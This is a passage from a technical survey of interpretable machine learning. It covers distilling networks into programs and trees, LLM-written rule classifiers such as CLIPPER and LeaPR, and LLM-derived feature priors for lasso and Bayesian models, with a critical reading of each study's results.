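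*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror a transformer's. The method approximates one kind of layer with simpler arithmetic, then translates the whole network into an equivalent program. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full translation would be 16,201,616 lines long. The method then removes as much as it can while the program still gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. This left three lines, which count how often each character appears and pick the most frequent.

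The method succeeded only on networks that generalized to longer strings. Huang and colleagues trained networks on short strings and tested them on strings up to three times as long. Among the networks that handled the longer strings, the method found short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. It found none for the six tasks and languages where the networks failed on longer strings. The researchers reasonably take this as a finding about the networks, since those that fail may contain no short algorithm to extract. But it limits the method's use for auditors, who would most like to read the networks that rely on brittle shortcuts. The researchers also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

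### Faults in the copy

A tree extracted from a network can inherit the network's faults. Bastani and colleagues started with a pole-balancing network that earned the maximum reward, and the tree they extracted from it did too. But the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. Engineers also want a controller to be stable, meaning that it brings the pole back to its balance point, and neither the network nor the tree was stable. The researchers got a stable tree only when they copied a different controller, one computed from the equations of motion.

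Copying a network can also add faults. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes scored perfectly in 50 test games. The researchers then formally checked the tree and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network didn't fail in that case, although they couldn't tell whether it failed in others. They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top.

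Ordinary tests can miss such cases because fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. A student might match a loan model's output for 99% of past applicants, nearly all aged 25 to 60, and still give a quite different output for an 85-year-old. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of how outsiders can copy a model by querying it, measures fidelity on ordinary test data and on inputs spread evenly over the full range of possible values.

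More labels help only if the labelled examples resemble the inputs the tree will be used on. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies TREPAN's approach to classifiers built on language models, and estimates how many labelled examples a tree needs for its error to stay below a chosen limit with high probability. Such guarantees hold for new inputs from the same source as the training examples. In the power-grid study, every training example came from a grid under stress, so the 78.3% agreement doesn't show how closely the tree matches the network when the lines are lightly loaded.

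## How do language models write classifiers as code?

Without a trained network to copy, a builder can have an LLM write a classifier from labelled examples. Most systems that do this, like CLIPPER, have the LLM propose code in a loop and score each attempt. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) traces the loop to FunSearch, a 2024 system that shows an LLM earlier attempts at a function and their scores so that it can write better ones. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 with larger models and new ways to keep the attempts diverse. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both look for a single program for the whole task. The systems below instead have the LLM write many small pieces of code, and mostly use a simple statistical procedure to weight each piece.

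### One round of CLIPPER

CLIPPER takes its reweighting scheme, boosting, from SLIPPER. The weights of the training examples always add up to 1. For a spam filter, a round goes like this:

1. Draw up to 100 messages at random, favouring those with high weights, and ask the LLM for one rule that covers some cluster of spam.
2. Run the rule on all the training messages. Let *p* be the total weight of the spam it covers and *q* the total weight of the legitimate mail it covers.
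3. Keep the rule if √*p* − √*q* beats the score of a default guess, such as calling every message legitimate. Otherwise discard it and adjust the default.
4. Give a rule that passes the weight *α* = ½ ln(*p*/*q*) in the final vote.
5. Multiply the weight of all the spam it covers by *e*^(−*α*) and the weight of all the legitimate mail it covers by *e*^*α*. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and return to step 1.

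If *p* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.05, the rule's weight is half the logarithm of 6, or about 0.90. The weight of the spam it covers is multiplied by 0.41, and the weight of the legitimate mail it covers is multiplied by 2.45. Each group then has a total weight of 0.12 before rescaling, so the same rule would get a weight of zero if the LLM proposed it again. The next sample will probably contain more of the spam the rule missed and more of the legitimate mail it covered by mistake.

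The score a new rule must beat also changes. CLIPPER starts by giving each class half the total weight, so the default guess scores zero and this rule is accepted with 0.32. Afterward, spam holds 36% of the weight and legitimate mail 64%. Calling everything legitimate now scores √0.64 − √0.36 = 0.2, which the next rule has to beat.

Kumar and colleagues published logs from a run on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. In this version the LLM could test up to six conditions per round with a tool that returned *p* and *q*. It started with married people with a high level of education, then added a requirement of at least 40 hours of work a week, then an age of at least 30. The age test removed a quarter of the remaining errors by weight without losing any correct cases. The harness accepted the rule, which had a *p* of 0.141 and a *q* of 0.016. In a later round the LLM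 proposed married managers who work at least 40 hours a week. That rule covered more high earners than low earners by weight (0.055 against 0.022), but it scored only 0.09 and the harness rejected it.

### Rules for tables

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER on seven public datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a customer will leave a phone company. The table shows the average percentage of test cases each method got wrong, by number of training examples. In this comparison, both CLIPPER and the LLM that wrote a whole classifier from one prompt had the coverage tool.

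| Method | 100 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Same LLM, one prompt | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
| SLIPPER, using all the data | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |

CLIPPER is more accurate with few training examples, but SLIPPER overtakes it by 600. This seems to be because SLIPPER searches all the training data for each rule, while the LLM's prompt includes only 100 examples. When Kumar and colleagues also limited SLIPPER to 100 examples per round, CLIPPER without the tool had lower error at all nine training-set sizes they tried, with 22.5% against 23.4% at 1,200 examples. On a separate group of datasets, prompts with 200 or 400 examples gave slightly higher error than prompts with 100.

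Giving the LLM statistics helped more. In the "hints" version of CLIPPER, SLIPPER's search finds the best single test for each column, and the prompt lists those tests. This version beat SLIPPER at eight of the nine sizes and lost only at 2,000 examples, by 21.6% to 21.3%. The strongest version of CLIPPER on tables therefore combines an LLM with a classical search. Its rule sets were longer than SLIPPER's, averaging 16.0 rules against 8.9 at 2,000 examples.

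The single prompt did no better with more data, but the loop's advantage may not come from boosting. A simpler loop, which deletes the examples each rule covers and then prompts for another, had an error of 22.5% with 1,200 examples. The comparison is a little unfair to the single prompt, which used less computation and had only one chance to pass the acceptance test.

The choice of LLM mattered little. With 250 examples, CLIPPER's errors were within 1.5 points of each other across six LLMs, including a small open-weight one.

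Kumar and colleagues think CLIPPER does well because the LLM has already learned something about subjects like income and credit. To test this, they replaced the names of datasets, columns, classes and categories with meaningless codes. At 250 examples, average error over eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. That small increase was enough to erase CLIPPER's advantage over SLIPPER, whose error on the same datasets was 23.1%. The effect varied a lot between datasets. Error rose by 3.3 points for predicting whether water is safe to drink and fell by 2.2 points for predicting who goes to college.

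An agent that can run any software may do better still. OpenAI's Sol, the model that sometimes fitted a decision tree and copied it out as if-then statements, had an average error of 20.7% on the seven datasets with 250 examples. When Kumar and colleagues forbade it to use or write a learning algorithm, its error rose to 22.9%. SLIPPER's error was 24.3% on the same training samples. The ban suited an experiment on what LLMs can write, but someone who just wants an accurate set of rules has reason to lift it. The evidence is thin because each figure rests on three training samples per dataset. Three other models that installed the same software did worse in those runs than the best competing system.

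### Rules for text

CLIPPER's lead is larger on text. Kumar and colleagues used two collections of spam and three of customer or film reviews. SLIPPER can test only whether a word is present, so they restricted CLIPPER to the same tests. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER could write regular expressions for the raw text, its error fell to 14.8%.

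SLIPPER is a weak baseline here. On YouTube comments, its error rose with more data and ended at 34.0%, five times that of the best conventional tree learner. That tree learner averaged 21.3% error over the five collections, so the real gap is probably closer to five or six points than to ten.

The LLM may also have seen these collections during its training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a set of economics abstracts, labelled by whether each paper used machine learning, whose labels came out after the LLM's training cutoff. With 750 examples, CLIPPER had an error of 6.9% on raw text, compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER could test only for words, its error rose to 9.0%, slightly worse than SLIPPER's. With 50 examples, the word-only version did better than SLIPPER, with an error of 13.6% compared with 17.7%. On labels it couldn't have memorised, the LLM's knowledge helped most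 when data was scarce, and CLIPPER's advantage with 750 examples depended on patterns that SLIPPER can't express.

Rules can also pull values out of text, such as a patient's sodium level from a medical note. Kumar and colleagues scored such rules by F1, which combines precision (the share of returned values that are correct) and recall (the share of requested values that the rules find). CLIPPER's Python functions scored 93.7 out of 100 and its regular expressions 90.8. The two were about equally precise, but the Python functions found more of the values. Regular expressions the researchers wrote with the much stronger Claude Fable 5.1 scored 95.3.

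A harder task was choosing the right medical calculator for a note from 55 options. With the most training data, CLIPPER chose correctly 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%.

### Repairing a rule set

In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), the LLM drafts a whole rule set and then repairs it. The system runs the draft on training data and sorts the failures into types, such as names that the rules missed. It gives the LLM the frequency of each type, with a few examples, and prompts it for a patch that adds, changes or deletes rules. The system keeps the patch only if the rules' precision improves, or their F1 score doesn't fall, on labelled data that the LLM hasn't seen.

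The main test was to find personal information in European Court of Human Rights decisions for removal. Some of this information, such as dates and case numbers, has a fixed format. The rest, such as names of people and places, has to be recognised by meaning. A single prompt produced rules with an F1 score of 74.2 on the first kind and 7.4 on the second. Repairs without the check on unseen data lowered the first score to 63.2 and raised the second to 38.2, because the LLM wrote patterns that fitted the failures it had just seen. Repairs with the check raised the scores to 83.5 and 44.4.

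When two rules disagree, RuleChef uses the one with higher priority and breaks ties by precision. To account for small samples, it uses a standard lower bound on each rule's precision. At a 95% confidence level, the bound is only 34% for a rule that was right 2 times out of 2, but 89% for one that was right 95 times out of 100. A small sample can hide a rule's errors. For example, one rule for quantities was right on both of its matches in the held-out data, but it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions.

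In a full test on 127 court decisions, a set of 22 rules found 71.9% of the passages that needed removal, with a precision of 73.8%. A neural network trained for the task found 91.9%, with a precision of 83.6%. The rules take 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with about 1.5 seconds for prompting an LLM, but a court using only the rules would publish more than a quarter of the identifying details.

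RuleChef can also learn from an LLM that is already in use, by treating the LLM's past answers as labels. This is a form of extraction. The operator can then use the rules to answer new queries that match a rule that has been precise enough, and send the rest to the LLM.

Kumar and colleagues compared RuleChef with CLIPPER on sorting bank customers' questions into five types, such as questions about exchange rates. Both systems used the same small LLM. CLIPPER had the lower error in all 50 runs. With 200 training questions, it got 8.0% wrong and RuleChef got 39.7% wrong. RuleChef usually ended up with one broad regular expression for each type, and these matched only about half of the test questions. The researchers assigned the most common type to the rest.

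CLIPPER's developers produced this result, although they used RuleChef's own script and settings. The test also penalises RuleChef for giving no answer when no rule applies, which it does by design. A rule set that accurately answers half the questions could still be useful if an LLM or a person handles the rest. As a complete classifier, though, CLIPPER is clearly better on this test.

### Screening rules with significance tests

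In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write rules that predict which startup founders will succeed, then screened the rules with standard statistics. Success means that the founder's company goes public, gets acquired or raises more than $500 million. Each rule is a line of Python that reads fields such as job titles and company sizes, so it runs without the LLM. Some earlier systems instead had an LLM apply every rule to every founder.

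The prompt shows 60 successful and 60 unsuccessful founders and asks for 30 rules. A rule survives if it meets three conditions:

- The founders it matches succeed more often than average.
- A binomial test gives a probability below 5% that chance alone would produce a success rate that high.
- It matches between 1% and 50% of all founders.

Nineteen of the first 30 rules passed the significance test. The strongest was whether the founder had previously sold a company or taken one public. Founders who had done so succeeded at three times the base rate of 9%. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each rule that passed. In a second round, the program groups founders by the rules they match, finds groups where successes and failures look alike, and asks the LLM what separates them.

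The final model had a precision of 37.5% on a benchmark of 4,500 founders, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o judging the founders directly. Mahesh and colleagues describe this as outperforming GPT-4o. But they tuned their model for a different measure, *F*₀.₅, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* and gives more importance to precision:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

On this measure the final model scored 25.0%, GPT-4o scored 25.7%, and the model from the first round scored 27.7%. So the second round of rules made the model more selective but not better overall. The final model's published score is also hard to reconcile with its precision of 37.5% and recall of 16.3%, which would give an *F*₀.₅ of about 29.8%. Averaging over five test splits may not account for so large a gap.

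A more basic problem with the test is that the researchers screened the rules on all 4,500 founders before splitting the data to measure accuracy, so the test cases had already helped select the rules. This tends to make results look better than they are, especially for narrow rules. Four of the five best second-round rules match fewer than 1% of founders, despite the stated minimum. The top rule, for founders with a background in cybersecurity, matches about 17 people, of whom about ten succeeded.

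Most of the paper's 11 authors have a commercial affiliation, eight with Vela Research and one with Amazon, though the Amazon author did the work outside his job there. Eight of the 11 also helped create the benchmark. An independent test on new founders would be much stronger evidence.

### Features for a forest of trees

Short rules work poorly on some raw inputs. If a decision tree for chess tests one square at a time, each test provides little information, and a tree that stops before testing all 64 squares may miss a queen. A tree that can test the material balance (the total value of White's pieces minus Black's) makes useful predictions after one or two tests. Poesia and Sampaio therefore have the LLM write features and use trees to combine them. They call the result a LeaPR (Learned Programmatic Representation) model. A commenter on Skalse's post had suggested something similar for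 chess.

Poesia and Sampaio offer two algorithms for producing the features. F2, or Features FunSearch, works on the whole dataset at once:

1. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the features written so far.
2. Measure how much each feature contributes to the forest's predictions.
3. Show the LLM the most important features and a random selection of the others, with their scores.
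4. Ask for ten new features, and repeat.

In one chess prompt, the number of squares that each side's pieces attack had an importance of 0.329, material balance had 0.199, and a measure of pressure on the kings had 0.005. F2 rescores all the features in every round. If it scored each feature only by how much it improved the forest when it was added, the earliest features would permanently keep the top scores, because the forest was still weak when they were added.

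D-ID3 grows a single tree and asks for features where the tree needs them:

1. Find the leaf that accounts for the most error.
2. Show the LLM the questions that lead to that leaf and, where possible, some of the examples that end up there.
3. Ask for features that would tell those examples apart.
4. Try the new features, and those proposed higher up the same branch, and split the leaf with the feature and threshold that leave the two halves most uniform.

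Suppose a leaf holds four chess positions in which White's chance of winning is 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. A feature that separates the first two from the last two reduces the variance from 650 to 25 on each side. As the tree grows, the positions in each leaf become more alike, and the features tend to become more specialised. One late feature adds up White's pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, giving more weight to those near promotion, and subtracts the same total for Black.

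Both algorithms return only the features. Poesia and Sampaio then use these features, up to 1,000 of them, to train the final predictor, a new random forest of 500 trees. A person can read any one feature, but a single chess model may use up to 50,000 lines of generated code.

For chess, the models learned to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, the strongest publicly available chess program. To choose a move, they evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the move that leads to the best one. The table shows each model's typical error in predicting the chance of winning, in percentage points, and how often it picks Stockfish's top move.

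| Predictor | Training positions | Typical error | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | n/a | 11.4% |
| Forest on the raw board | 200,000 | 24.8 | 14.5% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 15.6 | 17.2% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 16.0 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 16.1 | 30.3% |
| Transformer | 500 million | not given | 58.5% |

The better LeaPR player slightly beat a transformer trained on 250 times as much data, though LeaPR also drew on the LLM's existing knowledge of chess. When the transformer was given ten times more data still, it pulled far ahead, while LeaPR's forests barely improved with data beyond 200,000 positions. Poesia and Sampaio suggest that one cause may be that LeaPR computes each feature directly from the board, whereas a deep network builds features out of other features.

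GPT-4o mini's features gave the most accurate evaluations but led to poor moves. Choosing a move requires comparing positions that differ by only one move, and features that separate won games from lost ones may barely change between those positions.

On images, LeaPR improved only slightly on a forest that used raw pixels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the best LeaPR model reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the pixel forest and 98.8% for the best neural network. On small pictures of clothing, LeaPR scored 88.5% and the pixel forest 88.3%. The LLM wrote the features without seeing any of the images, given only the classes to separate. To tell an 8 from a 5, one feature counts the loose ends of the pen strokes, since an 8 has few and a 5 has some.

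LeaPR did much better at telling AI-written text from human writing, where its best model had an F1 score of 98.8, almost the same as the 99.0 of Ghostbuster, a specialised detector. Poesia and Sampaio then used SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, to see which features mattered. One of the top three was the share of quotation marks that are curly instead of straight. Each human-written text used only one kind, perhaps because of device settings, while AI-written texts often mixed them. This cue might fail if someone pastes the text into a program that standardises quotation marks.

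The Waterbird dataset tests for the same kind of weakness. It contains pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them in front of a matching background, so a model can do well by using the background. A LeaPR model was right on every land bird in front of land, but on only 84% of land birds in front of water. For one bird that it got wrong, two of the three most influential features had descriptions that mentioned vegetation. The LLM had also written features for the bird's own colours, but the forest didn't use them. Researchers deliberately built the misleading backgrounds into this dataset, so Poesia and Sampaio knew what to look for. The quotation marks are better evidence that readable features can expose a bad cue, because nobody had put them in the data as a test.

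## How do language models supply features and priors to small statistical models?

In CLIPPER and LeaPR, the LLM writes code. A statistician who would rather deploy an ordinary linear model or decision tree can instead use the LLM to make choices that the data alone don't determine. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 measurements for each of 200 patients. Because there are more variables than patients, many different linear models fit the data perfectly, and most will predict badly for new patients. An LLM has learned some medicine from text, so it may be able to identify which measurements are worth using.

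The LLM can use that knowledge in four main ways. It can select variables, set a penalty for each one, estimate how large each variable's coefficient is likely to be, or construct new variables from the old ones.

### Selecting variables by name

LMPriors, a 2022 method by Choi and colleagues, queries an LLM separately about each variable. It describes the task and the variable, then compares the probabilities of the answers "Y" and "N". Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2025), in *LLM-Select*, instead prompted LLMs for a numerical score of a variable's importance, such as the importance of blood pressure in predicting heart failure. They found that selection with the latest models of the time, such as GPT-4, was competitive with the lasso, a standard method that selects variables from data, even though the LLM was not given the training data.

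But this procedure doesn't check the scores against the data. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, tested what happens when the feature names are meaningless. They had activity levels for 1,592 genes in samples of two kinds of lymphoma, and replaced the names of the 800 most relevant genes with random strings. GPT-4o scored the renamed genes anyway and made up reasons, claiming for example that "PC6LOW" helps regulate the cell cycle. Selecting genes by these scores gave noticeably worse predictions than selecting them at random.

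### Setting penalties

Zhang and colleagues' own method uses the scores as penalties. It chooses the coefficients *β* that minimise

½ Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *β*₀ − Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ*β*ⱼ)² + *λ* Σⱼ *w*ⱼ|*β*ⱼ|

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes every nonzero coefficient, where *λ* sets the overall strength of the penalty and *w*ⱼ adjusts it for variable *j*. In the ordinary lasso, every *w*ⱼ is 1. Here the LLM sets the weights, giving low ones to variables it rates as important.

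Suppose a model predicts kidney damage from blood pressure and ward number, which are uncorrelated, centred, and scaled so that the squares of each add up to 1. In this case, the lasso moves each coefficient toward zero by *λw*ⱼ, stopping at zero. The table shows the coefficients when *λ* is 1.

| Variable | No penalty | Both weights 1 | LLM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 (*w* = 0.5) |
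| Ward number | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 (*w* = 1.5) |

With equal weights, the lasso drops blood pressure and keeps ward number, which happened to look useful in this sample. The LLM's weights reverse that. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the general rule that the lasso drops any variable whose marginal predictive benefit is no greater than the marginal increase in the penalty. As blood pressure's coefficient rises from zero, the first part of the formula falls at a rate of 0.8. The penalty rises at a rate of 1 with equal weights, so the lasso drops blood pressure, but at only 0.5 with the LLM's weight, so the lasso keeps it.

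LLM-Lasso limits the damage from bad scores by raising each of the LLM's penalties to a power *η*. It chooses *η* by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the training data and testing it on the rest. A penalty of 0.5 becomes 0.25 if *η* is 2. If *η* is 0, every penalty becomes 1, so the LLM has no influence. In the test with fake gene names, LLM-Lasso remained about as accurate as the plain lasso.

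With the real names, it classified lymphomas more accurately than the lasso did with the same number of genes. The GPT-4o version often selected genes such as BCL2 and BCL6, which earlier research had linked to one of these lymphomas turning into the other, while the plain lasso didn't select them consistently. The version that used OpenAI's o1 was also accurate, but many of its genes had less support in the literature, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain why it did well. Better accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the LLM contributed sound biological knowledge.

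LLM-Lasso is guaranteed to do no worse than the standard lasso only on the cross-validation score used to choose *η*, although Zhang and colleagues state the guarantee without that limit. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, simulated data with 1,000 variables, of which 20 mattered, and gave LLM-Lasso artificial weights of varying quality. With mediocre weights, its error in estimating the coefficients was up to 1.64 times the plain lasso's. In one such setting with 100 examples, it selected 35.6% of the irrelevant variables with the most favorable weights and none of the relevant variables with the least favorable. The predictions may have suffered less than the coefficients, but people interpret a linear model by reading its coefficients.

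### Stating a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes what someone believes about a coefficient before seeing the data. AutoElicit, a 2025 method, prompts an LLM for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient's prior. Suppose the LLM gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the estimate from the data alone is 0.1. If the data are sparse and the standard error of that estimate is 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.42. If there is enough data to reduce the standard error to 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.12. The prior therefore has the most effect, good or bad, when there are few examples.

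Skinner and colleagues use the LLM for a simpler judgement. Their LLM Sparsity Prior leaves the size of each coefficient to the data and changes only the prior probability that the variable belongs in the model:

*θ*ⱼ = *s* · *w*ⱼ^*η* / (average of *w*^*η* over all variables)

Here *s* is the baseline probability, and *w*ⱼ is the LLM's score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most important. If *s* is 2%, *η* is 1 and the average score is 2, a variable with a score of 5 gets a probability of 5% and one with a score of 1 gets 1%. The model learns *η* from the data, starting from a 50% chance that *η* is 0, in which case the scores have no effect. In the simulations, this method with random scores did almost exactly as well as the same model without an LLM.

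The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to score over 1,000 variables for predicting kidney injury after heart surgery, in five groups of 163 to 265 patients. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out patients, multiplied by 100. The first three columns of results come from a spike-and-slab model, which sets the coefficients of excluded variables to exactly zero. The last column comes from the spike-and-slab lasso, a related method.

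| Patients | No LLM | LLM states probabilities directly | LLM scores from 1 to 5 | Spike-and-slab lasso, no LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 4.34 | 4.60 | 4.11 | 3.81 |
| Female smokers | 8.00 | 10.61 | 7.31 | 7.17 |
| Black men | 6.83 | 10.21 | 6.29 | 6.31 |
| Liver disease | 3.66 | 4.93 | 3.63 | 3.49 |
| Weakened immune system | 17.57 | 18.52 | 17.17 | 14.30 |

The scores lowered the spike-and-slab model's error by 5% on average, whereas probabilities taken directly from the LLM increased it in every group. With the scores, the model also selected blood transfusion during surgery, a well-documented predictor of kidney injury that it otherwise missed. But switching to the spike-and-slab lasso helped more than using the LLM did in four of the five groups. Adding the LLM's scores to the lasso improved results slightly in four groups and worsened them slightly in the fifth.

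Among the patients over 80, the scores reduced the spike-and-slab model's error by 0.27 (standard error 0.13) with 100 training patients and by 0.19 (standard error 0.07) with 200. This fits the expectation that priors help most when data is scarce, but the standard errors are too large for this comparison to confirm it.

### Constructing new columns

Variable selection can't help if the useful quantity isn't in the table. A linear model with columns for height and weight can't calculate body mass index, because that requires dividing weight by the square of height. CAAFE (2023) gives an LLM a description of the dataset and prompts it for Python code that computes a new column. It keeps the column if predictions improve on held-out data. FeatLLM (2024) has the LLM write rules for each class from a few examples, turns each rule into a yes-or-no column, and fits a linear model to the columns.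 LLM-FE (2025) runs a longer search and shows the LLM earlier columns and their scores, much as LeaPR does with its chess features.

The new columns remain readable if their formulas are short. An ordinary statistical procedure sets their final weights, so a useless column can get little or no weight.

### Turning phrases into coefficients

Text has far more possible variables than a table of hospital records. One collection of 8,530 film-review sentences contains 147,426 different three-word phrases, 93% of which appear only once. A linear model with a separate coefficient for every phrase would have to learn most of them from a single sentence each.

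Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, addressed this with two methods they call Aug-imodels. Aug-Linear builds a linear model as follows:

1. Split each training text into words and short phrases.
2. Pass each phrase separately through BERT, an early language model, and record its embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for phrases with similar meanings.
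3. Add up the embeddings of all the phrases in each text.
4. Fit a linear model to these sums, which gives a single list of weights, *w*.
5. Multiply each phrase's embedding by *w*, number by number, and add up the results. Store the total as the phrase's coefficient.

If *φ*(*x*ᵢ) is the embedding of phrase *i*, the model's score is

*β* + *w* · Σᵢ *φ*(*x*ᵢ) = *β* + Σᵢ *w* · *φ*(*x*ᵢ)

The two sides are equal because the model only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so every phrase makes the same contribution wherever it appears. Once the coefficients are stored, BERT is no longer needed. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and *w* were (−1, 2). If "not bad" had the embedding (0.2, 0.9), its coefficient would be −0.2 + 1.8 = 1.6. If "bad" had the embedding (0.8, 0.1), its coefficient would be −0.6.

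One model trained on film reviews had negative coefficients for "not" and "bad" but a positive one for "not bad". When a model uses both single words and pairs, a review that contains "not bad" gets all three contributions, so a reader has to add them up to see their combined effect.

On four text-classification datasets, Aug-Linear averaged 87.7% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the best transparent baseline and 92.9% for BERT fine-tuned on each task. The gain over the best transparent baseline for each dataset ranged from 0.3 points on tweet emotions to 6.4 points on financial news. The finished model classifies a text by looking up coefficients in a dictionary and adding them, which is nearly instantaneous and needs no specialised hardware. With phrases of up to three words, it is about 1,000 times smaller than BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Singh and colleagues also tried using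 BERT for the texts where Aug-Linear's predictions had the lowest confidence. When Aug-Linear handled half the texts, the combined accuracy was about half a point below that of BERT alone.

A model 1,000 times smaller than BERT can still have 100,000 coefficients, though each prediction uses only the phrases in one text. Singh and colleagues are right that the deployed model's decisions are completely transparent, but the origin of its coefficients is harder to understand. In an ordinary word-count model, someone who wonders why "without resorting" counts as praise can look up the reviews that contain it. In Aug-Linear, the phrase's coefficient depends on its BERT embedding and on weights fitted to all the phrases. BERT had also been fine-tuned on the same labels, so the embeddings already contained some of what it had learned about the task.

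This is clearest for phrases that never appeared in training. Aug-Linear can also give them coefficients by passing them through BERT and multiplying by *w*. For three-word phrases that a model hadn't been trained on, these coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of the phrases' sentiment. A word-count model trained directly on three-word phrases reached 0.49. The inferred coefficients seem good on average, but readers can't check a doubtful one against training examples, because there are none for that phrase.

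The other method, Aug-Tree, leaves more of the LLM's contribution visible. An ordinary tree learner first finds the best phrase to split on, such as "not good". GPT-3 then lists 100 similar phrases, and the method removes those that would make the split less accurate on the training data. The resulting split might test whether the text contains "not good", "bad", "poor" or "dull". Three PhD students rated how well the added phrases matched the original, and the average ratings for the four datasets ranged from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings.

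A phrase that never occurs in the training data can't be tested on it, so it passes the filter automatically. Such phrases could also help most with new texts, and a reader can and should check them. For financial news, GPT-3 expanded "increased" to include "widened", which could just as easily describe a company's losses. The gains for single trees were sometimes small, and all the tree methods did worse than the linear ones.

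### Choosing interactions

A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve per feature, so it can't express how the effect of one feature depends on another. To fix this, a builder can add interaction terms, which depend on two or more features. Ten features have 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the builder has to choose a few of these combinations.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN-2 to choose the interactions for a GAM. TabPFN-2 is a large network trained to make predictions from tables, not a language model. The paper's method, TabDistill, gives TabPFN-2 the dataset, then hides different combinations of features and records how the predictions change. From these changes it estimates which groups of features jointly affect the prediction for each row, and it keeps the groups that come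 up most often. An ordinary algorithm then fits the GAM to the real data rather than to TabPFN-2's predictions, so the network only determines which interactions the GAM includes.

The researchers compared nine ways to choose interactions on 79 small datasets. When the GAM could have only one interaction, TabDistill's average rank on numerical predictions was 1.82, compared with 3.56 for FAST, the standard method. With eight interactions, the gap narrowed to 4.23 versus 4.91, since the choice matters less when the model has room for more terms. FAST was slightly ahead on one classification measure with five and six interactions. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, and average ranks don't measure how much the errors fell.

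TabDistill can find interactions among three or more features, whereas FAST considers only pairs. On 1,538 advertisements for used Fiat 500s, TabDistill found that price depended jointly on longitude, latitude and whether the car was a sports model. A reader can view that term as two maps, one for sports models and one for the rest, but a term with three continuous features would be much harder to display.

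### Bad associations and memorised data

Cross-validation protects against associations that don't predict the labels, but it can't detect prejudices that the labels share. An LLM might give postcode a low penalty in a loan model because its training text links certain neighbourhoods with debt. If past loan officers shared that view, postcode will predict their decisions and the model will keep it. A reader can spot postcode and delete it, but might overlook a stand-in for the same neighbourhoods, such as the branch where someone applied.

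An LLM may have memorised published tables, which was also a risk with CLIPPER's text collections. It may also have been trained on papers that report which columns predict the outcome, so its "prior" may include information from the test data. Replacing the column names with codes, as Kumar and colleagues did with CLIPPER, removes this advantage but also removes the LLM's legitimate knowledge of the subject, so this method can't separate the two.

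New or private data gives a cleaner test of whether LLMs help without having memorised the table. Zhang and colleagues used a table of 4,600 Spotify songs that came out after their LLMs' training cutoffs. Every LLM they tried improved on the plain lasso except the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters. Their lymphoma data and Skinner and colleagues' hospital records were unpublished, and on the hospital records the LLM's scores reduced the error by 5%. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the benefit, but these tests don't measure how much it inflates the results on public benchmarks. TabDistill is less exposed to this problem because TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables.

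## What changes when the rules are written in ordinary language?

Aug-Linear can store a coefficient for the phrase "not bad", but it can't test for an idea that can be worded in many ways. A shop that wants to find customers who asked for their money back would have to list every way of asking. In ordinary language, the rule can simply be "the review mentions a refund". Anyone can read that rule, but a computer can't run it directly, so a language model has to read each review and answer yes or no.

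The yes-or-no answers can be inputs to any of the transparent models, as they are to a logistic regression in *RLIE*. A reader can check the questions, the weights and the sum, but each answer comes from an opaque network, which has to run every time the system makes a decision. Unlike CLIPPER's code, a set of questions stops working if the provider withdraws the network, and its decisions can change when the provider updates the network, even if the wording stays the same. A spammer can also write text designed to mislead the network.

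A reader learns more from a tree when its questions leave less for the LLM to work out. A tree with the single question "Is this message spam?" is as short as possible, but it explains nothing because the LLM does the whole classification. The question "Does the message ask the reader to phone a number?" leaves the LLM much less to work out.

### Ten questions about a loan applicant

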